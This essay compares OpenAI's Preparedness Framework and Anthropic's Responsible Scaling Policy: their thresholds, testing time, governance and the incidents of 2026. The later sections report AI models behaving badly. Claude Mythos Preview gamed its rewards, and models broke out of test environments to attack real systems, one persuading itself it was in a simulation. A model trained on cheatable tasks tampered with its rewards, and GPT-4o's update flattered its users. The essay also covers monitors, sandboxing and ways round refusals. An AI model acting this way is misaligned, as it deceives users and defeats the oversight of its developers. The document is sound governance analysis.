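| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower with safeguards | From High upwards, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
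| Condition for further development | High or lower with safeguards | At Critical, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the scores | Outsiders test when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
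| Reports to the board | Monthly, without the board having to ask | A board committee can demand them |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No longer a priority |
| A rival's unsafe release | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse it | The same |

Under the 2025 version, a release goes through these steps:

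1. Staff describe how a model could cause severe harm and set thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group approves this threat model.
2. Before release, staff run automated tests with warning scores that they have set in advance.
3. The group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by human experts or a laboratory study.
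4. If the model has crossed one, staff report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
6. The chief executive or a delegate decides.

At the High capability level, the required protections depend on the type of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and stop users from misusing it. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model acting harmfully when staff use it widely. For AI self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls.

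OpenAI abandoned the second score because it considered the method flawed. Suppose, for example, a model answers 60% of questions on making a weapon, but only 5% once it has learned to refuse them. The second score, 5%, looks safe, but a user who gets around the refusals can still get answers to 60% of the questions. Staff now have to estimate how hard it is to get around the refusals and how quickly monitors would catch someone who did.

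This is a better way to study safeguards, but it sets no threshold they must meet. A commentary on the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair, because two honest people could read the same report and disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and the chief executive would decide.

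### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI kept the names of the levels but changed some of their definitions. In 2023, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon. Under the 2025 definitions, that ability alone makes a model High, so the limits on further development no longer apply, although OpenAI must still protect the model from theft.

The Critical level for cybersecurity, by contrast, became easier to reach. It used to require a model that could attack "all software projects", which even a very dangerous model might never have managed. Now a model reaches it by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems.

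OpenAI split model autonomy into several parts and still tracks self-improvement as a risk. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keep up that pace for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would already have gone through about three generations. The framework's leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, could trigger the halt sooner.

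In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model's ability to survive and replicate without human help as Critical. It now lists this ability, along with nuclear and radiological risk, as a "research category", which means it studies the risk but has set no level at which it must stop. OpenAI said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, and that threat models for self-replication were not mature enough.

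In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 version of the framework requires tests on a variant that rarely refuses, but mentions fine-tuning as a test method only for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. The change is easy to miss because OpenAI's change log presents it only as extra detail. Testing without fine-tuning is cheaper and quicker, but may miss abilities that a little extra training would bring out.

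The Preparedness team also lost its place in the written decision process. The 2023 framework listed the team's duties, including the monthly report that went straight to the board. The 2025 appendix on decisions assigns duties only to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board committee. The team kept doing the work, but without written duties it is easier to bypass or close quietly. Employees, however, gained the right to ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

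### Why persuasion left the list

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreparable. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that, as a result, OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

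In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much ordinary persuasion. But he doubted that any response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level for persuasion, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. His argument best supports continued testing. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with nuclear risk, without claiming that current models were dangerous.

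OpenAI partly reversed itself a year later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document for Californian and European law, lists "harmful manipulation" among the company's severe risks. The document has numbered danger tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company still prefers to monitor manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. The law seems to have led OpenAI to list the risk again, but not to set a threshold that could delay a launch.

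### If a rival releases first

Another new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a risk if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

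OpenAI argues from marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, strict limits on OpenAI's model burden honest biologists and programmers without preventing much crime. Critics saw the clause as a sign of commercial pressure. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to growing competition to release models quickly, and noted that OpenAI had already been accused of lowering its standards.

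OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Google DeepMind's framework, which simply lets staff consider a rival's model. Anthropic's protocol also takes competitors into account. Having to announce the change is better than dropping a rule silently. But OpenAI can't easily inspect a competitor's safeguards, so its staff would have to judge them mostly from public evidence, probably while their own launch waited.

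A less noticed passage may matter more than the clause that drew the criticism. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this or show that it remains safer than the rival. Its safeguards could therefore weaken through ordinary reviews, without the company ever using that clause.

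OpenAI did close off one route to lower standards. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives with what was available from tools in 2021, so a model can't lose its High rating just because a rival's release has made dangerous help common.

### The text in force now

The April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest full version. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it published the companion document in May. For some purposes, the companion uses a lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage from one incident. It still refers readers to the 2025 appendix for how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI also committed to publishing any material changes to the companion, and the reasons for them, within 30 days, a deadline that the Preparedness Framework does not include.

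In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its Preparedness Framework would "evolve" to cover safeguards during training as well as release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was under way.

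In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did delay parts of Astra's development. But it still had to work out what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release, which a written protocol is supposed to prevent.

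OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a further change, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI could then make decisions earlier, when less money depends on them. But the company writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas under the 2025 version, every release the framework covers goes to the group. The difference could be loose wording in a blog post, and a new framework would make clear whether the group's role has changed.

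### A week of tests for GPT-4o

Even a carefully worded threshold can stop a launch only if OpenAI's staff finish the right test before the decision and no one person can explain away a bad result. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum time for testing, and both let the chief executive overrule the advisers.

GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users in real time, was an early test of the 2023 version of the framework. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. Two months later the Washington Post reported that managers had set the launch date first and pressed the safety staff to finish the new tests in time, which gave them about a week. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

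OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the tests had been sufficient, but that this was not the best way to do them and the company was rethinking its approach. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since the team could have completed every test and reached the right answer and still had no time to investigate a surprising result.

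The framework set rules for the score but not for the time spent obtaining it, so OpenAI could rush the test and still comply fully. The party invitations are weak evidence that the result was decided in advance, since companies do cancel parties, but they suggest that a bad score would have been expensive and embarrassing to report.

### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the revised framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the process, including outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a new model designed to reason through problems, some testers had less than a week.

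OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The case for shorter testing has some merit. GPT-4 was a large step into the unknown, while later models often resemble ones that staff have already examined, and a computer can run in an hour what once took people weeks. Suppose testers have the same chance every day of finding a particular dangerous ability, and take 60 days on average to find it. They would have a 95% chance of finding it in 180 days, but only 11% in a week. If automation made the search ten times faster, the chance in a week would rise to 69%. Automation would then make up for much of the lost time, but testers would still miss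 almost a third of such abilities.

In practice, automation speeds up existing tests but does much less to uncover abilities that nobody has thought to look for. Finding those takes the experts and laboratory studies that the 2025 framework calls deep dives. The Safety Advisory Group can request a deep dive before a release, but it relies mainly on the quick tests to decide whether one is needed. If those tests miss something, the group may therefore see no reason to look more closely.

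OpenAI could have reduced this problem by reserving a minimum period for outside testers and extending it whenever they received a model late. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless model. A shorter minimum for small updates would limit these delays, as long as the people who want the launch don't decide which updates are small.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from the framework, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o far too agreeable, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. The model praised bad ideas, agreed with users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

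OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem on 2 May. To train the update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the company believed the new reward had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through the usual checks. It did well in offline evaluations, the standard tests that staff run before any user sees a model, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, but none of its release tests measured it. The company relied on the good results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

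The user trial was a particularly bad guide because it used nearly the same measure that had caused the problem. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 conversations, a rise in the share of satisfied users from 60% to 63% would mean 300 more satisfied users. If one conversation in a thousand pushed somebody towards a harmful decision, the trial would also contain about ten harmful conversations, and the people in them might well have clicked thumbs-up. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 100,000 harmful ones a day.

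The testers had the better evidence, but it was easy to discount. A comment like "it feels off" comes with no score or threshold, and nobody is obliged to act on it. NASA's engineers were in a similar position when managers asked them to prove that Columbia was in danger, although OpenAI could withdraw its update within days. OpenAI does not blame a deadline in its account. It shipped the update because the change looked like an improvement, which suggests that more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for flattery.

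Probably neither version of the Preparedness Framework would have caught the sycophancy problem. The planned persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's beliefs, get them to donate money or trick them into giving away passwords. A model that agrees with everything its users already think could score poorly on all of these tests and still harm those users. Restoring persuasion to the list would therefore not have been enough, and OpenAI needed a separate test for sycophancy.

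OpenAI promised several changes in the post-mortem:

- It would approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release even when the numbers looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and spot checks.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and add tests for sycophancy.
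- It would test more closely whether models followed its published principles of behaviour.
- It would let some users volunteer to try new versions early and comment on them.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first of these promises matters most for safety staff, because it means a tester's judgement can delay a launch even if no numerical test has failed. But OpenAI did not give testers a veto or say who would settle a disagreement between them and the product team. A tester who felt that the next update was slightly off would have a better argument than before, but would still need to persuade whoever approved the launch. OpenAI could show whether such concerns affect launches by publishing how often testers raised them and how many of those updates it then changed or held back.

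## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, three months before the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both documents tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic has an officer who carries out the policy, a channel through which staff can report breaches, and a trust that elects directors and has no financial stake in the company. It has revised the policy eight times. In February 2026 it withdrew the policy's central promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards weren't ready.

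### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matching a degree of danger with a set of protections. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, would need the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before its protections were ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

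The first version also required new tests every three months. They were supposed to give warning while a model was still short of a threshold by a margin of six times its effective compute. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses it found. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed an autonomy test without updating the policy. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also left out basic techniques for measuring a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts at a task and counting the best one. A model that succeeds on one try in five will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, so a single-try test can greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with it.

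Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its reporting of a three-day delay shows that it was checking its compliance. But its remedies included doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin. It said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. These reasons are sensible, but both changes also made the policy easier to follow, and Anthropic was relaxing requirements that it had itself missed.

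### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which no earlier model had triggered. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that testers had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that somebody might be able to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

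The protections included classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, controlled which trusted users could work without them, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. This is the clearest case of the RSP changing what Anthropic sold. It is weaker evidence that the policy could delay a launch, because the protections were ready when the model came out and outsiders can't tell whether the launch had to wait for them.

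Anthropic had also changed the policy twice in the preceding eight weeks. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the commitment to have the next level's tests ready, explaining that thresholds don't naturally come in groups. When Obsolete asked about the old promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out, correctly, that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the warning tests were still missing.

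On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered access, which was more likely to happen through bypassing the filters than through theft.

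That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing is awkward. Staff may have first examined the insider rule closely because it was about to apply, or they may have found that they couldn't meet it. Either way, the change meant Anthropic didn't have to choose between strengthening security and delaying the launch. There would be far less reason for suspicion if someone outside the launch, such as a board committee, had made the same change.

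According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the new filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them. This may not have broken the policy, which since October 2024 had let sufficiently trusted users work under access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a report that the 2026 version of the policy required.

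### The officer and the reporting channel

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the Responsible Scaling Officer unusually broad responsibilities. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and settles questions about how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

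On paper this is close to a shared release veto, which few safety staff have. But it isn't a strong one, because the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, who can dismiss the officer, or whether the officer may also run research or product development. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, calls for at least one senior executive who monitors risk and runs neither.

The officer also receives reports of non-compliance, including those about the officer's own decisions. Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict of interest. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a different recipient, with at least one option being an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach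 that poses a material safety risk.

Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report problems, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the procedures led to good decisions, so it would miss the form of decoupling in which staff follow every rule but the rules don't affect what the company decides.

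### Who can amend the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore can't veto a change, but it chooses most of the directors who vote on it. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

Anthropic designed the trust to have five members with no financial interest in the company, who would elect a growing share of its board. In December 2023 the trustees elected one of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

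When Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined Anthropic's board in early 2026, the company listed six directors, including him. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined later, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its Long-Term Benefit Trust were now a majority. If nobody had left in the meantime, the trust had appointed at least four of the seven directors.

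Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, keeps the trust's majority but also gives the founders a great deal of power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust can remove the directors it elected, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Liddell.

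In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had no such power in November 2023 and still got Sam Altman reinstated, so the trust would have good reason to hesitate before a confrontation. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee appointed in January 2026, is a former justice of California's supreme court. Such people may be well suited to judging whether executives are being honest with them, but they would need independent technical advice to challenge a test result.

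### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced almost the whole document.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 and its updates (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | No training or release, whatever competitors do | A commitment to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required standards for each threshold | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone |
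| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No roadmap | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |
| Outside opinion | Expert input on assessments | Public review of some Risk Reports |

Risk Reports must cover every publicly released model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic has to state how much risk remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify it. Executives preparing to sell shares had little commercial reason to publish what the August 2026 report contained. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages and revealed an internal model more capable than any that Anthropic had released. The company also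 raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low".

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic hopes that publishing them will help departments with different managers work together. Anthropic writes that it will try not to weaken a goal just because the company can't meet it.

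The commitment to delay now applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would delay such a model in two cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay lasts until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
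- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. The delay lasts until Anthropic's protections match theirs.

Neither case covers a close race against even one careless competitor, when a safety team would be under the most pressure. They also don't cover a race in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic remains free to pause and writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but it hasn't promised to.

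### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely.

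Anthropic's argument that a pause could backfire depends on how much more dangerous its competitors would become if it paused, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's inadequately protected model would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its competitors' models three. If the competitors didn't change, a pause would lower the total from four points to three. It would raise the total only if the competitors' models became more than one point riskier, perhaps because the competitors lost access to Anthropic's research or no longer felt they had to match its standards. A pause might instead make it easier for others to stop. The argument is a good reason to doubt that an unconditional pledge is always right, but it doesn't show that the pledge was wrong in 2026.

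Critics thought Anthropic was dropping a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". A year earlier, Obsolete had asked what a commitment means if the company can retract it without public scrutiny. Anthropic did announce and explain the 2026 change, so that complaint has less force here. A more serious objection is that the old pledge gave safety staff a rule to cite. Under Version 2.2, showing that the safeguards were inadequate was enough to show that the launch must wait. Now staff also have to win an argument about competitors, using information that competitors mostly keep secret.

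The timing again gives the critics some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later Anthropic removed that threshold from the policy. The nearest equivalent in the new version applies to a model that can replace the entire research staff or sharply accelerate progress. Anthropic still reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, which was part of the old requirement. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every clearly more capable model that followed, and it did so for Opus 4.6.

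Version 3.0 newly requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, which is the situation that worries the critics most. The trust can therefore block that justification, although it cannot block an amendment. OpenAI's clause on rivals does not require outside consent. Anthropic's executives still write the report, though, so they have the first say on how much the argument about competitors matters.

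Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down alone and is playing down its willingness to pay for safety. In the same document, as NDTV Profit notes, Anthropic warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The warning protects Anthropic from lawsuits if it pauses, but doesn't make a pause more likely.

### Four updates in five months

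Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, was still current in mid-November. The updates that led to it tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April Anthropic allowed the trust to require an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The trust's new power therefore matters a good deal until models reach that level.

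Other changes narrowed the policy. Anthropic used to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Since July it has had to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a lightly edited version. This is understandable because the company has grown and some of the material is sensitive, and it would still be hard to keep 200 people from speaking out. But Anthropic now chooses which employees can compare the full report with the public one, and they are among the few people who can tell whether an omission is misleading.

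Anthropic also adjusted the threshold for automated research twice, in April and July. To cross it through acceleration, overall progress has to double. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July, Anthropic added that a model doesn't cross this threshold if progress merely stays steady, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if human-led progress fell by half and AI made up the difference, AI would be doing half the work without crossing the threshold.

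Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. That is a fair definition of one danger, but a company that depends on its models for half of its research is vulnerable to sabotage by them long before progress doubles. Much of the protection therefore now has to come from the separate section on misaligned models.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic slowed some of its own work for part of 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes steps that began well before that summer's incidents.

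In February staff saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to game its rewards. It had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Staff discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. By spring Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded models for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to the practice tasks for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

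Also in early April, the security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, because Mythos had become an attractive target for well-funded attackers and staff were using many more autonomous agents. About 150 product engineers and some researchers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

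This effort did not cover the tests that outside companies ran on Anthropic's models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open. According to a letter from Representative Casar's office, the earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

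Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. During this time it built a monitor that alerts a person and blocks the attempt when a model tries to leave a test environment. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed.

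To find out whether faulty training tasks could cause such behaviour, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that could be completed by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe. These results support the decision to freeze and repair the tasks in April, although Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating explains every incident. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

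### Policy, incidents or judgement

The RSP did not require any of these pauses. Its commitments to delay depend on competitors and on a threshold for automated research, and Anthropic cited neither when it explained the pauses. The old pledge might not have required them either, since it concerned models that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and the July failures began with a misconfigured test. The policy may have helped indirectly, by making the company hire people who look for such problems and by setting public goals for security, but nobody outside the company can separate that influence from other causes.

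The incidents best explain the summer pauses. Anthropic ran the hacking tests until it learned of the incidents, and it might not have looked for them without OpenAI's disclosure. It later acknowledged that its own pre-release checks had given it no warning. Pausing hacking tests is also a limited form of caution, because it stops a dangerous activity but leaves the company knowing less about its models. The pause in training was probably a bigger sacrifice, since it delayed work on future products.

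Management's judgement explains the spring measures better. The security team identified a growing danger before any public incident, and executives let it take engineers from product work. That is stronger evidence of a safety team with real authority than anything in the RSP, because product teams gave up features they would otherwise have built. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, published while the company was under criticism for the July incidents. Executives can also move the 150 engineers back without amending a policy or asking the trust.

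### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported.

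Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He had no financial reason to flatter Anthropic, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it might in future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify going faster.

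His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had broken its policy or overruled a safety team. He did not work on a safety team. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejected the label of whistleblower because he had only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Some critics saw his exit as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation. People in AI safety groups did help spread his posts, but he said he had decided to leave on his own before asking them for advice.

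Coxon's more useful criticism was that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, and so conclude that they have to build the technology themselves. He made it in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish. He thought that a private company should not take such a gamble on everyone's behalf, and urged researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions instead of staying quiet. Anthropic gives much the same reasoning for dropping its unconditional pledge.

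Staff who stayed could speak too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Anthropic seems to give its staff more freedom to speak than Google gave Gebru, at least when the chief executive shares their concern.

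The reporting channel could have done little for Coxon because it exists for breaches of the RSP, and a company that races a careless competitor isn't breaching Version 3.4. An employee who thinks the policy itself is wrong has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who alone can propose a change, or raise the argument outside the company.

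## Technical safeguards at OpenAI and xAI

Technical safeguards keep running until somebody changes them, so they might withstand organisational pressure better than people or documents do. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both had serious failures that test this idea.

### Four layers and three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers of protection for its most advanced models:

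- Model alignment is training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.
- Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards are mainly classifiers that judge requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that people or programs can step in.

If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm or raise the alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox lets through one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one escape in ten. Together they allow one unnoticed escape per 1,000 attempts. If staff run a test without the monitor, the rate rises to one in 100, even though the sandbox is unchanged.

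OpenAI relies on different layers of protection as a model moves from research to employee use and then to customers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

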